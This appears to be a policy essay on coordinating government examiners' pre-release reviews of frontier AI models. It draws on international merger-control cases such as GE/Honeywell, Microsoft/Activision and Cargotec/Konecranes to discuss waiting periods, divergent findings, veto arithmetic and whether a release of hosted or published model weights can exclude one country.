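Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help improve the next one, which could give several examiners the same review window. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would apply only to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones and would let a government agency extend the wait substantially.

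In the example above, a 60-day wait would be long enough for three of the four examiners, and a 90-day wait would be long enough for all of them. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would be long enough only for the fastest examiner, and only if that examiner received the model on the first day.

However, the rule covers research and would not by itself stop the developer from selling the model during those 60 or 90 days. For the wait to help pre-deployment review, a law would have to give examiners access at the beginning and apply a similar wait to release. Amodei also proposes mandatory testing, and evaluators who work inside companies with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators could start before the model was finished, leaving them less to do during the wait, much as merger officials discuss a draft notification before the statutory period begins.

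Most critics think the wait is too short, but they judge it by how much it would slow the development of dangerous AI, not by how well it would coordinate reviews. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost indescribably inadequate.

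The first two estimates come from models of AI progress by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. Lifland also stresses how uncertain the figures are. Still, the effect is plausibly small because, as Gould and Bostock argue, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The small effect is a weakness for anyone who wants AI to slow down a great deal, but it helps with coordinating reviews, because examiners would get two or three months while the developer's research continued at nearly full speed. A wait on release would hurt the developer more, since it would also lose sales.

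### The slowest reviewer

The drawback of a common timetable is that everyone waits for the slowest reviewer. In the example, three bodies finish by day 45, but the fourth delays the model's release until day 90. That body might have too few staff, or it might work slowly to gain influence over the others. If a fifth country joined and wanted 120 days, the release would have to wait until day 120.

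The objection is right that the developer would wait at least 90 days, but the common timetable is not always the cause. If each of the four bodies could bar release until it had finished its review, the developer would have to wait that long anyway, just as merging companies wait for the last authority whose law imposes a standstill. Reviewing in parallel keeps the four periods from being added together. The objection is stronger where joining the timetable gives a body a power to bar release that it did not have before, or where a fast authority gives up its right to clear a release early in its own territory.

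Merger law uses deadlines to limit the problem. If the European Commission fails to decide in time, the law treats the merger as cleared. The same rule would be riskier for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the model could be approved just because the examiner lacked the staff to finish the review in time. A safer version would let an examiner that needs more time ask for one extension, with published reasons.

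Governments could also set a different waiting period for each stage of a model's release. For example, the developer might give the model to trusted partners after 30 days, sell access from its own servers after 45, and publish the weights only after 90. The slowest review would then delay only the publication of the weights, which nobody can reverse. This would work best if the longest review covered the dangers of publishing weights, and less well if it covered a risk that exists from the first day of release, such as hacking.

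The Western bodies currently have no standstill period that delays a launch until their reviews are finished, so the developer's launch date is their common deadline. An examiner that needs 90 days and gets 30 must either run a shallower test or report on a model that people are already using. The AI Office could still act on a late finding, but AISI and CAISI could only advise the developer to change or withdraw the model.

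## Different findings and incompatible decisions

Authorities can disagree about a merger even if they start their reviews together, share evidence and finish on the same day. García Pabón and Hogg distinguish divergence, where authorities reach different findings or outcomes on the same case, from conflict, where the companies cannot carry out all the decisions and the deal therefore cannot proceed as planned.

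When Zimmer bought Biomet in 2015, the American, Japanese and EU authorities broadly agreed about the effects of the deal but could not find one buyer for the assets that suited all of them. They therefore made separate agreements for the sale of assets in each jurisdiction. The agreements differed, but the companies could comply with all of them. They could not have done so if two authorities had insisted on different buyers for the same factory.

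García Pabón and Hogg consider divergence normal because each authority protects competition in its own territory. A conflict is more serious because it can stop a merger that would have benefited customers elsewhere.

### Three sources of divergence

The two authors trace divergence to local conditions, the law, and how officials gather and read evidence. Capobianco, Davies and Ennis (2014) give almost the same list in *Implication of Globalisation for Competition Policy*. Their example of local conditions is a merger of salmon producers. French consumers saw Scottish and Norwegian salmon as different products but British consumers did not, so the French market was narrower and the two countries' authorities reached different views.

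Amazon's attempt to buy iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum, is a larger example. iRobot's rivals sell through Amazon's store, and after the merger Amazon could have made their products harder to find or refused to sell them. Amazon would have had an incentive to do this only if it gained more from selling extra Roombas than it lost from selling fewer of the rivals' products.

The European Commission thought Amazon would probably gain from disadvantaging iRobot's rivals, because its store was the main place to compare and buy robot vacuum cleaners, especially in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The CMA agreed that Amazon could disadvantage them but thought it had no incentive to do so in Britain. Few British households owned a robot vacuum cleaner, although shops had sold them for about 20 years, and the CMA did not expect the market to grow much, according to Cullen International's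 *EU UK divergence on digital mergers Case 1 Amazon iRobot* (2024).

The CMA cleared Amazon's purchase of iRobot unconditionally in June 2023. Amazon offered the Commission no concessions and abandoned the purchase in January 2024, saying the deal had "no path to regulatory approval in the European Union". The FTC also had concerns. Local conditions, which García Pabón and Hogg call the least worrying source of divergence, contributed to a conflict here because Amazon could not buy only the British part of iRobot.

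Britain and New Zealand reached different decisions on Reckitt Benckiser's purchase of the K-Y brand of personal lubricants because their laws allowed different remedies. More than ten jurisdictions reviewed the deal in 2014 and 2015, and most approved it unconditionally. The British and New Zealand authorities applied the same legal test, defined the same markets and found the same harm to competition. Britain's CMA approved the deal after Reckitt Benckiser agreed to license the British K-Y business to another company for eight years. New Zealand's law allowed its authority to accept only structural conditions, such as the sale of a business. Reckitt Benckiser had not proposed one and none was available, so the authority refused clearance.

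Laws also differ in whose gains count. Suppose a merger would make customers $30 million a year worse off and save the companies $50 million. An authority that adds up everyone's gains and losses could clear it, while one that looks only at customers would object. Canada used the first approach until 2023, when it stopped letting companies defend a merger on the basis of cost savings. The European Commission counts savings only if the companies pass them on to consumers.

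Authorities with similar laws and markets may still interpret the evidence differently. Their notification forms differ, so they may not start with the same facts. They may also look for different kinds of harm. For example, only some of the authorities that reviewed the Dow-DuPont merger considered its effect on innovation. García Pabón and Hogg find that differences over evidence are the most common source of conflict.

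Some of these differences are systematic. A 2010 study cited by Capobianco and colleagues estimated that the EU would have challenged American mergers involving dominant companies about 12 percentage points more often than the American agencies did. The Americans were tougher on mergers that might help the remaining companies coordinate prices.

Officials within one authority also disagree. In 2011 and 2012, the FTC's commissioners split in 17% of the merger cases on which they voted. Capobianco and colleagues think authorities disagree with one another less often than that, perhaps because they try to avoid international disputes in finely balanced cases. The comparison is rough because the commissioners vote on only a small share of mergers, and most easy cases never reach them.

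It can be hard to tell which source caused a divergence. Booking, which runs a large hotel-booking site, tried to buy the flight-booking company eTraveli. The CMA cleared the deal after a first-phase review, but the Commission prohibited it in 2023 because it feared that flights would strengthen Booking's dominant position in hotels. The CMA had considered a similar concern, but found that eTraveli was not a very important source of customers for hotel-booking sites.

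Nicole Kar, a competition lawyer quoted in LexisNexis' *Trends in EU/UK parallel investigations post-Brexit*, says that the authorities commonly attribute both the Booking and the Amazon outcomes to differences in local demand. Linklaters' *Platypus / Rhino* (2024), a law firm's review of the year's cases, casts some doubt on this explanation, suggesting that the Commission may have applied a stricter standard to both companies because they run powerful platforms. The authorities have a reason to prefer the demand explanation, since it means neither of them was wrong. Because Amazon withdrew, the Commission never published a final decision that outsiders could compare with the CMA's.

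### GE and Honeywell

General Electric (GE), which made aircraft engines among many other products, announced in October 2000 that it would buy Honeywell, a maker of aerospace equipment. The deal between the two American companies was worth $42 billion, according to the US Department of Justice (2001).

The DOJ found problems in two areas where the companies competed: engines for American military helicopters, and heavy maintenance on certain Honeywell engines and power units. In May 2001 the companies agreed to sell Honeywell's helicopter engine business and to license a new competitor to do the maintenance.

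The DOJ saw no danger in the rest of the deal. Rivals had strong finances and invested heavily in new products, and customers reported deep discounts on engines. A GE subsidiary that bought aircraft might have favoured planes with Honeywell equipment, but the DOJ thought its share of purchases was too small to shut out rivals.

The European Commission prohibited the merger on 3 July 2001. Part of its reasoning was conventional, because it thought the deal would strengthen GE's dominant position in large jet engines. But Arnold & Porter's *Transatlantic Divergence in GE/Honeywell* (2002) identifies a different concern as the core of the decision, the "conglomerate" effect of combining companies whose products complement each other. The Commission's theory of bundling had four steps:

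1. GE made engines, and Honeywell made avionics, landing gear and other equipment for aircraft. No rival could supply such a wide range.
2. The merged company could offer aircraft makers a discount for buying a package, which a rival with only one of the products could not match.
3. Rivals would lose sales, and some would leave the market.
4. The merged company could then raise its prices, and airlines would eventually pay more.

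American officials saw the same discounts as a benefit to customers. Charles James, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division, said that American law protects "competition, not competitors", a remark quoted in his deputy's speech *GE-Honeywell* (Majoras, 2001). On the day of the prohibition, James said in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Charles A. James on the EU's Decision* (2001) that with the American conditions the merger would have been "procompetitive and beneficial to consumers".

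The third step therefore mattered most. Customers would keep the discounts if rivals responded to the packages by cutting their own prices or joining forces to offer packages too, but the discounts might not last if the rivals left the market. Nobody could observe the rivals' response in 2001, so each authority had to predict it. Kolasky, another DOJ official, noted that the Commission had never before prohibited a merger of two American companies that the American agencies had cleared.

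GE and Honeywell both appealed, and the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) ruled in December 2005. It upheld the prohibition because the companies' overlapping businesses would have created or strengthened dominant positions in three markets, which was enough to justify the decision. But the court also found "manifest errors of assessment" in the Commission's analysis of the merger's other effects (Gibson Dunn, 2005). According to the legal commentary *GE/Honeywell Appeal* (Mondaq), the court held that the Commission had not sufficiently proved its vertical and bundling theories.

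The court rejected the part of the decision that had most offended American officials but upheld the prohibition. The judgment did not establish that the Americans had been right about bundling, because a theory can be correct even if an authority fails to prove it. It also came too late to revive the merger, and the companies had appealed as a matter of principle.

Better evidence on how aircraft makers bought equipment, and on how rivals had responded to earlier package offers, might have narrowed the dispute by persuading the Commission to drop the bundling theory or by helping to prove it. If the Commission had dropped the theory, the remaining problem would have been overlapping businesses, which authorities often solve by requiring a sale. But the Commission had found all the companies' offers inadequate and might have done so again.

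A few more weeks would probably not have helped, because GE had become unwilling to concede more. The Commission turned down one proposal from GE in mid-June and another on 28 June. The next day Honeywell's chief executive suggested further concessions, according to ACHR News' *European Regulators Block GE-Honeywell Merger*. GE's chief executive, Jack Welch, refused to make them because he thought the Commission's demands cut "the heart out of the strategic rationale of our deal".

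### Microsoft and Activision

In January 2022 Microsoft, which makes the Xbox games console, agreed to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for about $69 billion. The British and EU authorities had the same worry about cloud gaming, in which a game runs on a distant server and the player streams it over the internet. Microsoft had its own cloud gaming service and could have withheld Activision's popular games from competing services.

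Microsoft offered to license the games to cloud gaming providers for ten years without charging royalties. The CMA considered this inadequate and blocked the merger in April 2023. The Commission accepted the licences and cleared the merger the following month.

The two authorities disagreed about behavioural conditions such as these licences. A licence leaves the games with a company that has a reason to favour its own service, so someone has to check for ten years that the company complies. Terms written for a young market may also become unsuitable as the market changes. But a licence can address the problem without losing the merger's benefits, and competing services can start using the games at once.

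The disagreement was predictable. In early 2023, before either decision, Linklaters' *Is breaking up that hard to do?* described the CMA as having long opposed behavioural conditions. But the Commission believed the law required it to accept an imperfect behavioural condition if it was a proportionate response to the harm. Linklaters named the Microsoft case as a key test of this difference.

The FTC asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction to stop the merger. The judge refused in July 2023, partly because Microsoft had agreed to keep Activision's game *Call of Duty* available on competing consoles and to supply games to several cloud services. Long-term access agreements satisfied the Commission and helped Microsoft defeat the FTC in court, but they did not satisfy the CMA.

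Britain was now the main obstacle, so Microsoft notified the CMA of a new version of the deal, in which the French games company Ubisoft would buy Activision's cloud streaming rights outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which comprises the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Cullen International's *EU UK divergence on digital mergers Case 2 Microsoft Activision Blizzard* (2024) calls this unusual. The CMA cleared the new version in October 2023 with light additional commitments. The British and EU decisions were now different but compatible, with licences protecting cloud gaming services in the EEA and Ubisoft controlling the rights in Britain and the rest of the world.

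The CMA agreed with the Commission about the harm and had examined the same ten-year licences, so more information would probably not have changed its first decision. The two regulators disagreed about how far to trust Microsoft's promises. Time helped mainly by letting Microsoft design a different deal. GE had no comparable option, because the Commission objected to the combination of businesses that made the merger attractive.

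The CMA's policy has since moved towards the Commission's. Matthew Hall, a lawyer quoted by LexisNexis, thinks the CMA would now probably accept Microsoft's original offer. There is other evidence for his prediction. The British government has pressed the CMA to support economic growth, and the CMA relied on behavioural conditions when it approved the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three in 2024. White & Case, a law firm, reports that the CMA's draft guidance of October 2025 was also more open to such conditions. If Hall is right, the CMA could reach the opposite decision on the same facts only a few years later.

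### How often authorities disagree

A year before the GE decision, *Multijurisdictional Mergers* (2000), a chapter by an American government advisory committee, found that parallel reviews had mostly produced consistent outcomes. García Pabón and Hogg reach a similar conclusion from 20 mergers that the Commission and the CMA reviewed in parallel in the first two years after Britain left the EU's merger system. They report that both authorities cleared ten unconditionally, that five had conditions covering both jurisdictions, and that four had outcomes that differed but did not conflict.

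These figures leave one merger unexplained. The count comes from Linklaters, but the firm's own list shows four mergers, not five, with conditions from both authorities. The companies withdrew two others, Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm and the purchase of the airline Air Europa by IAG, which owns British Airways.

In one of the four divergent cases, the decisions also conflicted. Cargotec and Konecranes, which both make container-handling equipment for ports, agreed to a $5 billion merger in 2020. They offered to take assets out of each company and combine them into a new competitor. The Commission accepted this offer in February 2022. The CMA rejected it in March because the asset packages lacked important capabilities and combining them would be complex and risky. According to the CMA, the companies declined to consider selling one of their existing divisions instead. The companies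 then abandoned the merger.

Better information exchange might have mattered more here than in the Microsoft case. Linklaters notes that customers and potential buyers seem to have told the CMA and the Commission different things about the proposed sale. The authorities could not easily compare this evidence because waivers are harder to obtain from third parties than from the merging companies. By jointly interviewing the same people, officials could at least have found out whether the views really differed. But British clearance might not have saved the deal, because the DOJ announced on the day of the CMA's decision that it considered the merger problematic, according to Gibson Dunn's *CMA Stops the Show* (2022).

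Linklaters later reviewed the next eleven parallel cases, up to February 2024. The table combines its two lists. A case counts as a conflict if one authority cleared the deal and the other's objection stopped it or forced a change, whichever came first.

| Outcome | First 20 cases | Next 11 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities cleared it unconditionally | 10 | 3 |
| Both cleared it with conditions | 4 | 2 |
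| The companies withdrew before either authority cleared it | 2 | 1 |
| Outcomes diverged without conflict | 3 | 2 |
| Outcomes conflicted | 1 | 3 |

The three later conflicts were over deals by Amazon, Booking and Microsoft. On this count, about one parallel case in eight ended in conflict, which is more than "rare" suggests. The true share of all deals is lower, because the lists leave out mergers that the CMA looked at informally and decided not to investigate. The number of cases is also small. Two of the three later conflicts arose because the Commission was stricter than the CMA.

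Newer counts measure how often outcomes differ, not how often they conflict. Covington's *Divergent Outcomes in 2023 Merger Cases* finds that 40% of the reviews both authorities opened in 2023 ended differently. LexisNexis counts 39 parallel reviews completed by the end of 2024, of which 25 had the same outcome and 14 did not. Most of the 25 were easy cases, with 16 cleared unconditionally in the first phase. The authorities agreed less often when at least one of them imposed conditions or a prohibition. This happened in another 16 cases, and the outcomes differed in nine of them.

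The best-known estimate in money is about $100 billion. García Pabón and Hogg present it as the value of mergers that received inconsistent treatment between 2000 and 2014. It comes from Capobianco and colleagues, who call it a probable figure and name three deals in a footnote:

- GE's purchase of Honeywell, at $45 billion
- the merger of the mining companies Glencore and Xstrata, at $41 billion
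- Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas, at $13 billion

These add up to $99 billion, or $86 billion without Boeing's purchase, which it announced in 1996, before the period began. A disagreement stopped only one of the three mergers, GE and Honeywell's. Glencore and Xstrata completed theirs after authorities imposed different conditions. The estimate therefore shows that a few very large deals attracted inconsistent decisions, but it is weak evidence of how common conflict was or what it cost. The loss from stopping a deal also differs from the deal's value, and could be small or even negative if the merger would have harmed customers. Nobody seems to have updated the figure, although Microsoft's deal alone would add about $69 billion.

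### When examiners disagree about a model

The merger cases suggest how examiners of frontier models might come to disagree, although the comparison is an inference from merger practice.

Two examiners may reach different findings about the same model because they tested it differently. They may give it different tools, more or less time on each task, or a different number of attempts. One may test it with its safeguards on, to see what an ordinary user could do, while the other tests it with them off, to see what the model is capable of. Both findings could be correct even if only one examiner reports a serious danger.

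Examiners can also reach different findings by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated cyberattack in 30% of attempts, and two examiners each run the same test ten times. They have agreed to raise a concern if the model succeeds at least four times. Each examiner has about a 35% chance of seeing that many successes, so the probability that only one of them raises a concern is about 46%. If each runs the test 100 times and the threshold is 40 successes, that probability falls to about 4%.

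This kind of disagreement is the easiest to reduce, and more information helps directly. Examiners can compare their methods, run one another's tests or pool their results. Because they can repeat a test on the same version of a model, they would do better than the authorities in the Cargotec case, which could not easily compare what customers had told them. But if every examiner used identical tests, they would all miss the same dangers, so they should probably agree on a core set of tests and keep some of their own.

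Examiners also have to predict what harm a test result implies, and the GE case is the better guide to how they might disagree. Two examiners may agree that a model is very good at finding flaws in software, but one expects defenders to use it to repair their systems, while the other expects criminals to attack before the repairs are finished. Similarly, American and EU officials agreed on the immediate effect of package discounts but predicted different consequences. More laboratory tests would not settle this kind of disagreement, though evidence on how quickly organisations repair known flaws might help. The answer may also vary by country, as the importance of Amazon's store did, because a country whose hospitals run old software has more to fear from the same model.

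Examiners might agree on the test results and the forecast and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. They might also disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, as the CMA and the Commission did about Microsoft's licences. A developer's promise to monitor users and close suspicious accounts resembles a behavioural condition, because it works only while the developer keeps it. Removing dangerous material from the training data is closer to a structural condition, because it changes the model itself. One examiner may accept the promise to monitor users, while another may insist that the developer remove the dangerous material from the training data.

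Sharing more test data would do little to prevent incompatible decisions, but examiners could state before testing what results would worry them and which safeguards they would accept. A developer would then learn of any disagreement between examiners in time to redesign its safeguards, as Microsoft redesigned its deal, and an examiner would find it harder to change the threshold to favour a particular company. The statements could be general enough not to reveal the test questions.

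Examiners who agree on their findings may still have to act differently because their legal powers differ. If AISI and the AI Office both found a dangerous weakness in a model's safeguards, only the AI Office could require the developer to fix it. The American tests also cover only hacking, so a developer might receive a clean result from one government and a warning from another that had examined a different question.

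In the K-Y case, Britain allowed the deal on condition of a licence, but New Zealand's authority prohibited it because it had no power to accept that licence. An AI regulator that could only approve or refuse a release would face the same problem whenever a developer offered a safeguard that did not change the model itself. Drafters could avoid this by giving the regulator the power to attach conditions, which would let it accept a solution that other regulators had already accepted.

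At present, most disagreements over models would be divergences. If AISI advised against releasing a model and the AI Office raised no objection, the developer could lawfully release it in both places. The disagreement could still do harm, because the developer could publicise the favourable finding and keep quiet about the other. If the examiners did not publish their findings, outsiders might never learn that they had disagreed.

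## When one authority's refusal binds everyone

Companies usually cannot complete a cross-border merger if one authority refuses it, whereas an AI developer can release a model even if one examiner has warned against it. The merging companies sign one contract and close one deal for the whole business, so clearance in nine countries is of little use if a tenth refuses. García Pabón and Hogg find that the worldwide outcome of a cross-border merger usually matches the most conservative authority's decision.

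For example, in 2018 the American retailer Walmart announced it would buy Cornershop, an online grocery delivery service in Chile and Mexico. Chile's authority cleared the deal without conditions, because only about 1% of shopping there took place online and Walmart's competitors were planning similar services. Mexico's authority defined the market more narrowly and thought new competitors would find it hard to enter. It prohibited the deal, so the purchase failed in both countries.

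The strictest authorities can also set conditions that apply everywhere. When Dow Chemical and DuPont merged in 2017, the European, Canadian and Chinese authorities feared a loss of innovation and made the companies sell almost all of DuPont's global research and development business. The American, Brazilian and Colombian authorities had not asked for the sale, but it changed the merged company in their markets too.

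In December 2001, five months after the European Commission stopped GE from buying Honeywell, FTC chairman Timothy Muris said that the most restrictive regime might decide a deal's fate, according to the legal guide *Representing Parties in Mergers Subject to Multijurisdictional Review*. *The International Antitrust Paradox* (Hartley, 2026) calls this a "most restrictive regulator" equilibrium. Hartley's data on large cross-border mergers suggest that a few pivotal jurisdictions disproportionately influence outcomes.

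One authority's refusal can block a merger everywhere only if the companies cannot exclude its country from the deal and have too much business there to leave. Otherwise, they can complete the merger elsewhere by excluding that country or withdrawing from it.

### The arithmetic of ten reviewers

Suppose ten authorities review a merger and each has a 3% chance of blocking it, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten let it through is 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 74%, so the deal has about a one-in-four chance of failing.

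In reality the decisions are not independent, because the authorities examine the same companies, read many of the same documents and talk to one another. Almost all of them would worry about a merger of the only two makers of a product, and none would worry about a merger of two companies that hardly compete. Suppose instead that one deal in ten is troublesome, and that each authority blocks 30% of the troublesome deals and none of the others. Each authority still blocks 3% of all deals, but all ten now clear about 90% of deals, because the refusals are concentrated on the same few. If the ten authorities always agreed, they would clear 97%.

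Dryden and Dubowitz (2024), in *Multi-jurisdictional merger control accounting for decisional errors*, ask how often such a system makes the wrong decision. In their model, half of all mergers are harmful, each authority judges correctly 75% of the time, the authorities' mistakes are independent, and any one authority can stop a deal worldwide. The table shows the results as percentages of all mergers.

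| Number of authorities | Good mergers blocked | Harmful mergers cleared | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 28.9% | 0.8% | 29.7% |
| 5 | 38.1% | 0.05% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 47.2% | Almost none | 47.2% |

A mistake by one authority is enough to block a good merger, while a harmful merger goes through only if every authority makes a mistake. If one of three authorities refuses a merger and the other two clear it, the model implies that the merger is three times as likely to be good as harmful.

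Dryden and Dubowitz therefore suggest that an authority should be more confident before it blocks a merger that others are also reviewing. In their model with three authorities, the best threshold for blocking is about 74% confidence that the merger is harmful. This cuts the error rate to 17.7%, lower than a single authority's. Alternatively, each authority could abstain from about 30% of cases, but this reduces the error rate only to 27%. A majority vote would have the lowest error rate, 15.6%, but would require fundamental legal change.

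The two economists present their numbers as illustrations. A 25% error rate may be realistic for borderline cases but is too high for the many easy ones, and cooperation between authorities would make the results less extreme. The economists also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is questionable for AI models. Under their other assumptions, three vetoes are better than one if wrongly clearing a case does more than 1.4 times as much harm as wrongly blocking it. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model could easily do that much harm. Ten vetoes are better than three only if a wrong clearance does at least about 23 times as much harm as a wrong block. Even these figures may overstate the protection that extra vetoes give, because examiners who use similar tests will tend to miss the same dangers.

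### Threats to leave a small country

Merging companies sometimes tell a small country's authority that they may leave its market if it demands too much. Suppose a merger is worth $500 million to the companies, and their business in one small country is worth $100 million. If that country prohibits the merger, the companies gain more by leaving and merging everywhere else. Customers there could then lose both suppliers, which may be worse than losing the competition between them. If the local business were worth $800 million, the companies would do better to give up the merger.

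García Pabón and Hogg find that a country's share of the companies' sales matters more than the size of its economy. A small country can greatly influence a merger between companies that operate in only a few places. Its threat to block the merger is also more credible once larger jurisdictions have cleared the deal.

Authorities facing such a threat apply their usual rules, then consider how likely the companies are to leave and what would happen if they did. García Pabón and Hogg report that the threat generally doesn't change the outcome. But they give no figures, and an authority that had given in would have little reason to say so. If no condition would solve the problem, even the smallest authority can prohibit a merger, and the companies may then abandon it worldwide.

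### How Israel kept out of a cement merger

An authority can also let a merger proceed elsewhere while keeping the merger's effects out of its own territory. Israel did this in 2020 when the Turkish company Çimsa bought the white cement business of CEMEX, a Mexican company. The factory and other assets were in Spain, and Israel imported all its white cement, so the Israeli authority had no local plant it could order the companies to sell. Protecting Israeli buyers by blocking the deal would have meant stopping the sale of a Spanish factory.

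Instead, it approved the purchase in July on condition that the companies reach an agreement with a new supplier. The supplier had to have the resources and skills to import at least as much white cement into Israel. The condition was meant to remove the merger's effects in Israel without changing the deal in Spain.

Spain's authority cleared the purchase in September after an in-depth review, on the condition that the companies sell some assets in certain regions of Spain. It had tested its conditions with competitors and the main customers, according to its press release (CNMC (2020)). García Pabón and Hogg say these sales would not have solved Israel's problem.

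The condition had much the same effect as taking Israel out of the deal. It was possible because another importer could serve the Israeli market separately. GE and Honeywell could not have made a similar arrangement for Europe, because aircraft makers buy engines for planes they sell around the world. Microsoft managed a partial separation when it sold the rights to stream Activision's games from the cloud outside the European Economic Area.

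### Can a developer leave out one country?

A model release is separable if the developer can make it in one jurisdiction and withhold it in another. Whether this is possible depends on who holds the model's weights and who may use them.

| Form of use | Can the developer leave out one country? | Can it withdraw the model later? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted on the developer's servers | Yes, though some users will get around the block | Yes |
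| Published weights | Hardly | No |
| Used only inside the developer | There is no public release to divide | Yes |

A developer that hosts a model can refuse customers based on their billing address or internet location. Determined users can fake their location, but most businesses will not rely on an account they may lose. A hosted release is therefore much easier to divide by country than Amazon's purchase of iRobot or Walmart's purchase of Cornershop.

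One government's refusal does not bind everyone once a model's weights have been published. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model and six smaller models derived from it, under a licence that allows almost any use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of holding weights back, observes that this put capable reasoning models outside any single American developer's release process. A government could block the download sites at its border, but people elsewhere would still have copies.

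Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced its Kimi K3 model and offered hosted access to it on 16 July 2026, then published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model or excluded a country during those eleven days, but could do neither effectively once the weights were public. To prevent an irreversible release, an examiner would have had to finish its tests, and persuade Moonshot to wait, before 27 July.

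However, some published models are harder to run than others. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and needs a powerful group of servers, while some of the small R1 models need far less. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore proposes recording when different groups can run a model, as well as when its developer announces it, hosts it and publishes the weights.

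If a developer uses a model only internally, a foreign authority has no local release to refuse. The EU's AI Act may still cover such models, as Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). If it does, the European Commission could regulate a model that isn't sold in Europe, but the Commission's practical influence would depend on the developer's other business there.

### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

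Of the 375 models in GovAI's study, 11% (about 41) reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% (about 26) in Britain (Figueiredo, 2026).

News reports differ on the cause. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, attributes the EU figure to data protection rules. Figueiredo reports more narrowly that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation accounted for most of the delays that had a regulatory cause. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model in the period they studied, but warned that its enforcement might cause delays later.

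Companies have also delayed AI products in Europe. Google launched AI Overviews, which puts AI-written answers above its search results, in the United States in May 2024. It then began extending it to more than 100 countries but held it back in Europe. Apple and Meta also delayed AI products there, according to CEPA, a think tank. The companies said they were being careful about European law, while many European policymakers suspected them of trying to discredit the law.

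If the policymakers were right, the delays worked like a merging company's threat to leave a small country. The later record fits the companies' explanation somewhat better. GovAI found that developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model from the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies had become better at complying and that regulators had clarified the data protection rules. But the companies might also have abandoned a tactic that wasn't working.

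By then the gap had moved to models such as GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos, which developers offered only to selected organisations. GovAI thinks that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

These cases show that developers can divide a hosted release by country, and even by customer. They provide less evidence about what a safety refusal would achieve, because the companies held the models back because of legal worries, American restrictions or reasons of their own. None of these sources describes a European examiner testing a frontier model, judging it too dangerous and keeping it out.

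### When the most permissive authority matters most

A refusal that covers only one country works well against harm that stays there. If a model gives bad advice about local law or mishandles users' personal data, keeping the model out of the country protects most residents.

A refusal that applies in only one country works badly against harm that crosses borders. Suppose France refuses a model because it is too good at breaking into computers, and the developer releases it in 50 other countries. A criminal in any of them could use it against a French hospital, but the hospital could not lawfully use it to find the flaws in its own systems.

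When one approval is enough to make a dangerous model available to attackers, adding authorities makes its release more likely. Suppose ten authorities each have a 90% chance of refusing the model, independently of one another. If all ten had to approve the release, as in a merger, it would almost certainly be blocked. But if one approval is enough, all ten must refuse, and the probability of that is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the model would be released about two times in three. Correlated decisions help here as well, because authorities that share their evidence are more likely to refuse the same model.

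The most permissive authority does not always matter this much. A small country with relaxed rules makes little difference if no developer wants to release a model only there. For published weights, the government that matters most is usually that of the country where the developer is based, because one upload there can supply the rest of the world. If that country's law requires no approval, as in the United States at present, the developer doesn't need to find a permissive authority.

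### Can large markets and chips restore the veto?

An authority that refuses a model could regain some of its influence if its market is large. The Commission can now keep a model off the EU market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer with many European customers may prefer to fix a problem everywhere rather than maintain a separate European version. The European examiners would then protect people in countries that had never tested the model.

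Anthropic's dealings with the EU offer some support for this argument. In May 2026 the company declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that once the Commission's powers began in August, it would ensure it got access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access in September, so the new powers may have helped, although American restrictions had caused part of the delay. OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model before the powers began.

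Giving an examiner access also costs a developer much less than giving up a release. Suppose a model would earn $10 billion a year worldwide, including $2 billion in the EU. If the Commission demanded that the developer withdraw it everywhere, the developer would lose less by leaving the EU. But it might reasonably spend $500 million a year on a safeguard for all users to stay in the EU market. An authority over a large market can therefore get improvements more easily than it can stop a release worldwide, unless it can also threaten the developer's other products.

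A country's refusal has the least influence over a developer that gives its model weights away and sells little in that country. Such a developer can ignore the prohibition, much as a merging company can leave a small market. Moonshot has more to lose than a developer that only publishes weights, because it also sells hosted access.

Governments that control advanced chips or cloud services could reach developers that don't depend on customers in their countries by making approval of a model a condition of supplying the computing power to train or run it. This would work best before training, or for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few organisations can run on their own equipment. It would do little about a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, or about chips a developer already owns. Few governments have this control, so Britain's AI Security Institute could be the first to find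 a danger and still have to persuade Washington to act on it.

The case for requiring several authorities' approval is therefore strongest for publishing model weights, because publication takes effect everywhere and nobody can reverse it. For hosted models, each country could decide for itself and warn the others about dangers that cross borders. A joint veto over publication would work only if the governments where developers are based took part, which would mean letting foreign examiners hold up releases by their own companies.

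## Relying on another authority's review and conditions

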